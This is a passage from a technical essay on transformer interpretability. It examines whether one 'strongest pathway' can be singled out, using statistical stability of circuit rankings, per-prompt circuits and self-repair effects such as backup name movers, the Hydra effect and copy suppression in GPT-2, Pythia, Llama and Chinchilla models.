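Exact patching produced the best circuits in GPT-2 small. But it did much worse than its approximations in Qwen, and on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that they used fewer examples for this slow method. Another is that the effect of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

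The second reason limits what the benchmark can show about a strongest pathway, because a good score means that the chosen connections work well together, while the standard concerns which single pathway contributed most. A method could identify that pathway correctly and still build a poor circuit around it. The test also replaced activations with values from an altered prompt, which favours methods that used the same replacement during the search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark, where the organisers scored circuits by the area under their performance curve. Two entries could both score well while ranking different pathways first.

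### One strong head against three weaker ones

Even with the same measure, the winner can change depending on how heads are grouped into pathways. Suppose one head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference, three other heads contribute 0.8 each, and the contributions are additive. If each head counts as a separate pathway, the first head is the strongest, with 29% of the total of 3.4. If the other three count as one pathway, that pathway is the strongest, with 2.4, or 71%.

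Neither answer is a measurement error. The three heads might do the same job, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do, which would be a good reason to treat them as one pathway. But any two of them together would also contribute more than the first head, so a grouping has to be justified by something other than the result, such as a shared function. The grouping is more convincing if the researcher chose it before measuring the contributions.

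The standard units of a transformer are already groups. An MLP layer combines thousands of neurons, and an explanation in terms of components ranks that whole layer against single attention heads. Li and Subramani found that in Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers made up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits. Ranking by component would tend to explain very different answers by the same few layers.

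Li and Subramani also compared how much a task's accuracy fell when they ablated its own circuit and when they ablated other tasks' circuits. With circuits of whole components from EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others did. With circuits of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model has much circuitry specific to a task, depending on whether they studied components or neurons.

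### Whether the disagreement is harmful

A defender of the standard can reply that researchers who use different measures are often answering different questions. For the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name. They recommend average values if the researcher takes it as given that the model will predict a name and wants to know how it picks the right one. Two researchers following this advice may name different components and both be right. On this view, their disagreement does harm only when they don't state which question they are answering.

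The reply works well for Yavuz's 12 neurons. It is reasonable to ask which neurons the model's margin depends on, and also to ask which neurons help the model choose Paris here rather than Stockholm, but neuron 692 is a good answer only to the first question. The reply also works for grouping, because the strongest single head and the strongest group of heads with one function can differ without contradiction.

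A difference in the question being measured doesn't explain the errors that Zhang and Wang found, because attribution patching and activation patching have the same target. How much of Mahale's 73.2% it explains is unclear. The type of ablation, the corrupted prompts and the metric help define the question. The random seed doesn't, and neither does the discovery method's objective if it is only a means of estimating the same effects. Standardising the metric left the other choices to vary, so the remaining 59.4% includes both differences in the question and disagreements about the answer to the same question.

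The reply also makes the standard harder to meet. "Head 9.9 was the strongest pathway" would have to become something like "Of all single heads, head 9.9 caused the largest drop in the preference for Mary when we replaced its output with its output from a sentence with a third name." A researcher could still try several measures, report the one with the most appealing winner, and state the question afterwards. Registering the question in advance, as Mahale did with the analysis plan, would make this harder.

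An experiment could settle the dispute by fixing the candidate pathways, inputs, replacement values and score, then ranking the candidates with several methods and checking the leading ones with exact interventions. If the same pathway came first nearly every time, across several models and tasks, "strongest" would describe the model once those choices are specified. If first place still depended on the method, the winner would mostly reflect the researcher's choice of method. Current evidence falls between these two outcomes, since discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones but far from uniform. The experiment should also record the winner's lead, because a small measurement error can change first place only if another pathway is close behind.

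## Near-ties and winners that change with the input

Two researchers who use the same method can identify different pathways as the strongest because they tested different prompts. A pathway's contribution varies from prompt to prompt, so its average over a sample is only an estimate. Such disagreement is most likely when two pathways contribute about equally.

Suppose that one pathway contributes 1.00 on average over all sentences of some kind, and another contributes 0.95. From one sentence to the next, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a researcher tests $n$ sentences, the average difference has a typical error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the weaker pathway ranks first with a probability of about

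$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05}{0.5/\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\big(-0.1\sqrt{n}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Sentences tested | Typical error of the gap | Wrong pathway ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | under 0.1% |

If the gap were half as large, the researcher would need four times as many sentences to be equally certain. More rivals also make mistakes more likely. With ten rivals at 0.95, all varying in the same way, at least one would overtake the leader in slightly more than half of samples of 100 sentences.

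A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of noising each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. A connection's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. If two pathways' contributions each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them also has a standard deviation of 0.5. With edge attribution patching, the fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so a ranking based on it needs many more prompts.

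Measuring both pathways on the same prompts helps, because anything that raises or lowers both contributions together cancels out in the difference between them. If the correlation between the two contributions were 0.9, the error rate with 100 sentences would fall from 16% to about 1%.

### Intervals on the gap and on the rank

A researcher with one sample of prompts can use the bootstrap to estimate how reliable the average gap is. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original prompts, with replacement, so that some prompts occur more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates the average gap, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a measured gap of 0.05, this range would run from about −0.05 to 0.15 with 100 prompts, and from about 0.02 to 0.08 with 1,000, which excludes zero.

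The interval has to be for the gap itself. With 1,000 prompts, the separate intervals for the two pathways would be about 0.97 to 1.03 and 0.92 to 0.98. Because these overlap, a reader might infer a tie even though the interval for the gap excludes one.

The researcher can also use the same resamples to put an interval on each candidate's rank, by ranking all the candidates in each resample and recording how often each comes first, second and so on. In the example with 100 prompts and a measured gap of 0.05, the leader would come first in about 84% of resamples. If the researcher has already used these prompts to pick the two leading heads out of 144, the results will be too favourable to the winner, which probably came first partly by luck. Repeating the selection in every resample reveals this bias, and measuring the gap on new prompts avoids it.

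### What resampling does to EAP-IG circuits

Méloux and colleagues applied the bootstrap to whole circuits. They resampled the prompts 100 times, ran EAP-IG on each resample, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The overlap is the number of connections in both circuits as a share of those in either:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 67% | 39% | 34% |
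| Subject-verb agreement | 100% | 66% | 69% |
| Completing a year with a later one | – | 42% | 33% |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 80% over at least 100 resamples. Only one of these eight cases passes.

Overlap averaged about 79% when the researchers generated new datasets of the same kind, higher than when they resampled one dataset. This is odd, because a bootstrap resample should vary about as much as a new dataset of the same size. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object task, circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the model on 66% of sentences, compared with 15% for those from new datasets. The two experiments therefore probably differed in more than how the researchers drew the prompts, and the figures in the table may overstate how unstable a good circuit would be.

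Low overlap also doesn't show that the strongest pathway changed. Some of the circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had only about seven connections. Replacing the weakest of seven would lower the overlap to 75% without changing which one is strongest. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts all connections equally and could miss a stable core. GPT-2 small may have such a core. When they varied the method's settings on the year task and collected 330 circuits, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. The connection from MLP layer 10 to the output was in 91.5% of the circuits, and the one from head 9.9 to the output was in 83.9%. A connection can be selected often without ranking first, so a claim that it is the strongest still needs the interval on its rank.

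### Averages and single answers

More prompts make an average more precise, but the average may still describe few of the individual answers. Suppose pathway X contributes 3 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while pathway Y always contributes 1. X averages 1.2 and ranks first. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its lead would be about 0.11 to 0.29, leaving little doubt about the ranking. Yet Y contributes more on 60% of prompts, so naming X as the strongest pathway for every answer would be wrong more often than not.

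A small change in the input can change which pathways contribute to the output. In the three-pathway example, A writes 2.0, C writes 1.0, and the backup B, which writes $\max(0,\,1.8 - A)$, writes nothing. On a slightly different input, A might write only 1.7. B would then write 0.1, C would still write 1.0, and the output would fall from 3.0 to 2.8.

| Measure | A, B, C when A writes 2.0 | A, B, C when A writes 1.7 |
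|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 2.0, 0, 1.0 | 1.7, 0.1, 1.0 |
| Gradient times activation | 2.0, 0, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 1.0 |
| Zero ablation | 0.2, 0, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 1.0 |

By the gradient-based score, A drops from first place to last and C becomes the winner. Below 1.8, any small increase in A lowers B by the same amount, so the gradient is zero. A still writes more than C, and its own output has fallen by only 15%. A drop from 1.81 to 1.79 would have the same effect on the ranking. The other two measures each keep the same winner on both inputs, so this instability comes from using the slope at a single point. (In real models too, how strongly backups respond varies from prompt to prompt.)

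If half the prompts had A at 2.0 and half had it at 1.7, A's average gradient score would be 1.0, the same as C's. The averages would be tied even though either A or C leads by 1.0 on every prompt. A researcher who finds a near-tie should therefore check how the gap varies across prompts before concluding that the pathways contribute about equally.

### Circuits for single prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts with the components that write directly towards the answer and works backwards by asking why each attention head attended to a particular token:

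1. Split the residual stream that the head reads into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output further along the directions to which the head responds.
2. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each piece raised the head's attention to that token.
3. Remove the pieces in order, largest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
4. Treat the removed pieces as the cause, and repeat the procedure for any attention heads that wrote them.

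This takes one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the average circuit for a single indirect object sentence has 85 nodes and 154 connections.

The circuits formed clear clusters. In GPT-2 small, they depended heavily on whether the sentence begins "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". In Pythia-160M, they depended on smaller differences in wording. The same heads received different information in different clusters, so the model identified the right name in different ways. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already found subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small, using learned features in place of heads. But its features corresponded closely to the known types of head, including name movers 9.6 and 9.9.

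Whether the strongest pathway changes with the input can depend on what counts as a pathway. The same name mover could be the strongest single head for both name orders, even if the whole chain that leads to "Mary" differs between them, so an explanation of the chain that is right for one order may be wrong for the other. These experiments don't show how often that happens, because ACC++ selects pieces by their effect on attention weights and doesn't rank whole chains by their contribution to the answer.

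### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani measured how much circuits vary between examples of the same task. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. They then built a task circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task when they ablate that task's circuit than when they ablate another task's.

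| Units and method | Median consistency | Specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components hardly change between examples, but they are also much the same for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker. Circuits made of neurons are specific to the task but change almost completely between examples. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, learned features behaved much like neurons rather than combining the advantages of both.

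This trade-off is a problem for the strongest-pathway standard. A component such as Yavuz's neuron 692 may come first on every prompt because the model always relies on it, so naming it explains little about a particular answer. But some components were both stable and fairly specific, namely those in the circuit for addition but not in the circuit for the task it was compared with. Ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

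The low consistency of neurons is weaker evidence against a stable winner than it looks. The top 10% contains about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons per example, depending on the model. The same neuron could stay in first place while almost all the others changed, and the consistency figures wouldn't show it.

### When different circuits do the same thing

A defender of the standard could reply that a model may work the same way on two inputs even if the circuits look different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the best support for this reply, using a pure copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from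 each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. They used ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output.

In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, only slightly less than the 38.5% overlap between circuits from separate samples of the same band. Most of the variation therefore did not come from how common the words were. The differences had little effect on performance. On new samples from the same band, circuits kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy. Connections that the study attributed to one band helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped on that band. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

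The researchers then checked whether their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt tells the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying and left the memorised answers intact, while ablating the MLP layers did the reverse. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% when the rule was the same, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

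These results still support part of the standard. When the researchers scored the connections with EAP-IG, those that changed between word bands mostly ranked near or below the cut-off for inclusion, while those common to all conditions ranked well above it. The instability therefore seems to affect mainly weak connections, and the standard is about the strongest. The attention heads that do the copying were also concentrated in the part common to all conditions. In the largest model, that part included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads. The explanation "the model copied the word with its induction heads" would therefore be stable across the bands.

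However, that explanation describes a group of heads by what they do, without identifying which head or connection contributed most. The transfer tests can't identify it either, because they only show what a circuit can do in isolation. Even if two connections are interchangeable, calling one the strongest requires a measurement on the prompt in question.

Treating two different winners as the same pathway in effect also fails when the inputs use different routes. In the small two-rule models, an explanation that named the attention heads would be right for one type of prompt and wrong for the other, and an average over both types would hide this. The copying task was a favourable case because it has only one mechanism. For tasks that may have several, a researcher should check that circuits transfer between inputs before treating the winners as equivalent.

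### Three ways to report an unstable winner

A researcher can respond to an unstable winner by declaring a tie below a stated gap, by naming the winner separately for each input, or by reporting how often each pathway wins. The two invented pairs from above, with 1,000 prompts each, would give these reports:

| Report | 1.00 against 0.95 | X (3 or 0) against Y (always 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | the first pathway | X |
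| Tie if the average gap is below 0.1 | tie | X |
| Winner for each input | sometimes one, sometimes the other | X or Y, depending on the prompt |
| Share of prompts won | 54% to 46% | 40% to 60% |

(The 54% assumes that the per-prompt difference follows a normal distribution.)

Declaring a tie prevents an explanation from leaving out a pathway that matters almost as much as the winner. The threshold should account for both the size of the gap and its uncertainty, because with enough prompts even a trivial lead becomes statistically certain. The researcher can then no longer report a single winner, and has to defend a partly arbitrary threshold. Ties can also be inconsistent. With a threshold of 0.07, a pathway at 0.95 ties with pathways at 1.00 and 0.90, but the pathway at 1.00 beats the one at 0.90. The rule also doesn't help with X and Y, because their averages are too far apart to count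 as a tie.

Naming the winner for each input best fits the standard when the question is why the model gave one particular answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that for a fixed prompt and a fixed corrupted version, exact patching gives a definite effect with no sampling error. However, the winner for one sentence may not be the winner for the next. Exact patching of many components for every answer also takes a lot of compute, and the fast estimates are noisy on single prompts. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters more, because the result isn't averaged over many prompts.

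Reporting how often each pathway wins shows how much the winner varies. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) did something similar for sets of heads in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, repeating a search 20 times with small batches of examples and mapping how often it selected each head. This revealed a difference between tasks that a single list of top heads would have hidden. A few heads appeared in almost every run for judging grammar and checking sums, but arithmetic word problems had no such dominant heads.

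But a win counts the same whether the lead was 0.01 or 2, so win frequencies ignore the size of the contributions. They also depend on the mix of prompts, and they don't identify which pathway was responsible for a particular answer. Readers could also confuse them with the bootstrap frequencies. In the near-tie, the first pathway wins on 54% of prompts no matter how many the researcher tests, but with 1,000 prompts its average contribution is the largest in more than 99% of bootstrap samples.

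The most informative way to support a claim about a model's general behaviour is probably to report the share of prompts a pathway wins, along with the average gap and its interval. Explaining a single answer still requires measuring the pathways on that prompt.

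## What happens when the strongest pathway is removed

In the three-pathway example, removing A lowers the total by only 0.2, although A writes 2.0, because B starts to write once A is gone. In real language models, later parts can also respond differently after an ablation and restore some of the answer, an effect called self-repair. Researchers established this in experiments from 2022 to 2024, using models that are small or old by current standards.

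### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking whether they had overlooked any name movers. Most types of head in their circuit for the sentence about Mary and John had several copies, so they ablated all three known name movers at once to look for more. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name should come next but removes which name it should be. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though these heads had written most strongly toward the answer.

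The researchers then repeated their path patching in the model without name movers. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors, and the researchers called eight of them backup name movers. The count is partly arbitrary because it depends on a 2% cut-off for effect size. The eight heads also behave differently from one another when the name movers are intact. Four act much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and one mainly copies "John". The last attends to the second "John" and lowers the score for that name.

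The two heads that normally write against "Mary" also had a less negative combined effect, and head 10.7 started to write towards "Mary". The answer therefore survived partly because backup heads wrote more towards it and partly because these opposing heads wrote less against it.

Gong and colleagues remeasured the same case in 2026. Removing the three name movers reduced the average margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups had 1.9 times the effect of the separate removals added together. If the heads worked independently, that ratio would be 1.

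### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a larger model and on a different task. They used a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which continues with "baseball". They measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit of all tokens.

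For every attention and MLP layer, researchers compared the direct effect with the total effect of ablating the layer, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes what the layer writes and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. Instead, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

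To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20's direct effect on the answer grew much larger, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace severed ones. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the token the model is about to choose, also lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering erasure.

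The researchers illustrate the difference with two toy models, in which an early part writes 1 and a later part reacts to it:

| | Normal run | Early part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

In both cases the early part has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, but with erasure its contribution never reaches the output.

McGrath and colleagues then added up all the changes in later layers. If $m$ is the ablated layer, the compensation is

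$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l \text{ after } m} \big( \mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_l \big).$$

Across the prompts, compensation grew roughly in proportion to the direct effect of the ablated layer. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that directly added 1.0 to the answer's logit would lower that logit by only about 0.3. The relationship was closest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. This figure measures how predictable compensation was, not how much of the answer it restored. Later attention layers did most of the compensating when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from weaker erasure in the MLP layers.

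### The repair of a single head

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so some of these effects might disappear with smaller ablations. Rushing and Nanda tested this by ablating single attention heads in Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B on general text instead of one chosen task. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

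where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect.

In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Its output is replaced with one from unrelated text that adds almost nothing to the right token's logit, so the head's direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. For pathway A in the three-pathway example, the formula gives −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8, which is exactly what B adds to the logit after A is removed.

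Self-repair can exceed the head's direct effect, and the model then does better without the head. Self-repair can also be negative for a head that helped, because later components may do worse without that head's output. Rushing and Nanda treat these negative values as breakage and do not consider them.

The researchers looked mainly at the 2% of tokens on which each head wrote most strongly towards the right answer, because a head does little on most tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete. The researchers also plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Head 20.14 could have a large direct effect, but that effect had no clear relationship to how much the model lost without the head. The smaller ablations had not made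 the results any cleaner.

### Repair by normalisation

Some of the repair after an ablation comes from normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions when the ablation shrinks the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda had at first expected attention heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of the repair.

The effect is easiest to isolate in the last layer of a Pythia model. Attention and MLP run side by side there, so only normalisation comes after the ablated head. If normalisation divides the stream by a factor $S$ in the normal run and by $S'$ after the ablation, then

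$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the factor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the factor offsets almost two fifths of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's contribution.

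Rushing and Nanda use their figure of around 30% for normalisation's role to describe two different quantities. In their measurements, it is the share of a head's direct effect that normalisation restores. In their discussion, it is the share of all self-repair that comes from normalisation. If the direct effect is 0.5 and total self-repair is 0.3, normalisation contributes 0.15 by the first definition, which is half of the repair, and 0.09 by the second. They also capped each token's share between 0% and 100% because dividing by very small direct effects gave extreme values. They describe the result as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

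### Anti-erasure neurons

Erasure explains another part of self-repair. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds to this by subtracting 0.7, leaving 0.3. Ablating the early component also stops the later one from subtracting. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3, although the ablated component had a direct effect of 1.0, and the difference of 0.7 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

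The researchers traced much of the compensation to small sets of neurons. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When the researchers ablated head 30.8, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Such neurons frequently lowered the correct token's score in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation.

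The neurons that compensate vary from answer to answer, though. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most for more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons in the layer also changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled out. An explanation that names the few strongest anti-erasure neurons would therefore apply to only one prompt, and even for that prompt it would leave out many small changes.

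### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of erasure is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two that write against "Mary". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, described what it does on general text. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love".
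3. It then writes against "love", which makes "war" more likely by comparison.

To test this account, the researchers removed everything from the head's output except these two behaviours, attending to a predicted word and lowering its score. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The head therefore opposes the right answer on the name task because earlier components happen to copy that word, not because it is specialised in opposing right answers.

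This also explains why removing the name movers helps to restore their own answer. They predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. Without them the prediction is weaker, and the head has less to suppress. To measure how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of self-repair due to head $c$ is

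$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together account for 39%. They can also compensate for each other. If a researcher ablates 10.7, the copied word is still a strong prediction when it reaches 11.10, which then suppresses it more.

The backup name movers work differently:

| | Response when name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After removal of the name movers |
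|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | attend to it more | lower its score | suppress it less |
| Backup heads | attend to it less | raise its score | copy it more |

It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to. In one experiment, McDougall and colleagues removed from the later heads' input only the parts of the name movers' output that don't directly raise the score of "Mary". Most backup heads reacted about as strongly as when the whole output was removed. The name movers must therefore send these heads some other signal that indicates whether the name still needs copying, but the researchers did not identify it.

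### Why models compensate

A model never loses a head in normal use, so it is puzzling that it works so well without one. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because DeepMind's Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. Dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally damage components even without dropout, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

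Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers improve, where they can, on a preliminary answer in the residual stream. On this view, several heads can copy the name, and the first to do so also signals that the name has been copied. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names, which supports this view. These heads also copy names on some ordinary text with nothing ablated, so "backup" may describe their role on one task rather than a special type of head.

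The same researchers also give evidence against this idea. They had the impression that there is no self-repair for induction heads or for heads that attend to the previous token. Models also contain chains of components, such as the one through the S-inhibition heads, that are hard to see as repeated attempts at one job. Normalisation compensates even though no component has learned to do so. Some self-repair may therefore be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no real input would produce.

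### Evidence from later models

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these findings to more models, although most of it does not repeat the original measurements. The broadest test, by Gong and colleagues, covered eight models from six architecture families, all outside the GPT-2 family. They removed a set of important heads and identified other heads whose effect then grew. Adding these heads to an incomplete circuit improved it more than adding the same number of random heads. This suggests that compensating heads are common, but it doesn't show how much of an answer survives when the strongest head is removed.

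In the experiment on true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues found compensation in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. When they disturbed the one or two neurons behind a verdict, later components that had opposed the verdict opposed it less. They take this weaker opposition to be the whole explanation of self-repair. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does. The experiment also covers only one task, with the verdict read from a single token.

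*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's definition of self-repair to name mover 9.9 while training continued on the indirect object task. Self-repair grew roughly linearly with training until its behaviour changed abruptly. The hypothesized reason is that dropout and a stronger circuit produce more backup heads.

Erasure, at least, occurs without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between the two outputs, which is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated directions, averaged about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one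 layer's output, the next layer's reversal changed to match. But they found no such pattern in GPT-2, so these reversals can't explain what happens to the name movers in that model. A reversal in the residual stream also doesn't necessarily affect the final answer.

### How self-repair changes the ranking

If researchers rank pathways by ablating them one at a time, self-repair can give the strongest writer a low score because its backup compensates for the loss. The backup can score zero because the writer is still active when researchers ablate the backup. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating heads one at a time hardly distinguished the backup name movers from other heads. A randomly chosen backup scored above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

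Self-repair can change the ranking of heads when it restores a larger share of some heads' effects than others'. If it restored 60% of every head's effect, the same head would still come first. But if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, removing it has a net effect of only 0.2, which ranks it below a head with a direct effect of 0.3 and no self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair differs greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head, so such reversals are likely whenever the leading heads are fairly close.

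Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuits because a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effect usually leaves them above the threshold for inclusion. This is less reassuring for the strongest-pathway standard, which requires identifying which component matters most, not just including the important ones.

Ranking by direct effect avoids the problem with backups, but it can overrate a component whose output later components partly cancel. Suppose one head writes 1.0 towards the answer, later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, and a second head writes 0.5, which nothing cancels. The first head ranks higher by direct effect, but ablating it lowers the answer's score by only 0.3, so the second head ranks higher by ablation. Ablation is arguably the better guide in this case, because the neurons already cancel 0.7 of the first head's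 contribution in the normal run. When there is a backup, it compensates only after the ablation, so direct effect is the better guide to how the model produced its answer.

When the two measures differ, the researcher has to check what the compensating components wrote before the ablation to know which measure to trust. If they wrote against the answer, the gap comes from erasure, and if they wrote almost nothing, it comes from a backup. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, keeps the rescaling from adding to the gap.

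## Whether a backup belongs in the explanation

In the three-pathway example, A writes 2.0 towards the answer, and the backup B writes nothing unless A weakens. An explanation that names A and omits B describes the normal run correctly, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of deleting A would be badly wrong. Whether the omission is an error therefore depends on what the explanation is for and on whether real backups are as inactive as B. Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about the second question.

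### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller borrows a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have shattered the bottle, the shattering is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so a test that removes one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. *Representation in large language models* (2025) still counts each such cause as having played a causal role.

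Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. This is called preemption. Removing Suzy's throw still makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks, but in this case only her rock breaks it.

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. He thinks ablation finds the active component but misses its backup until the active one is removed. However, ablation finds the active component only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for its loss. In the three-pathway example, removing A causes a drop of 0.2, so a researcher who ignored effects below 0.5 would miss A as well as B.

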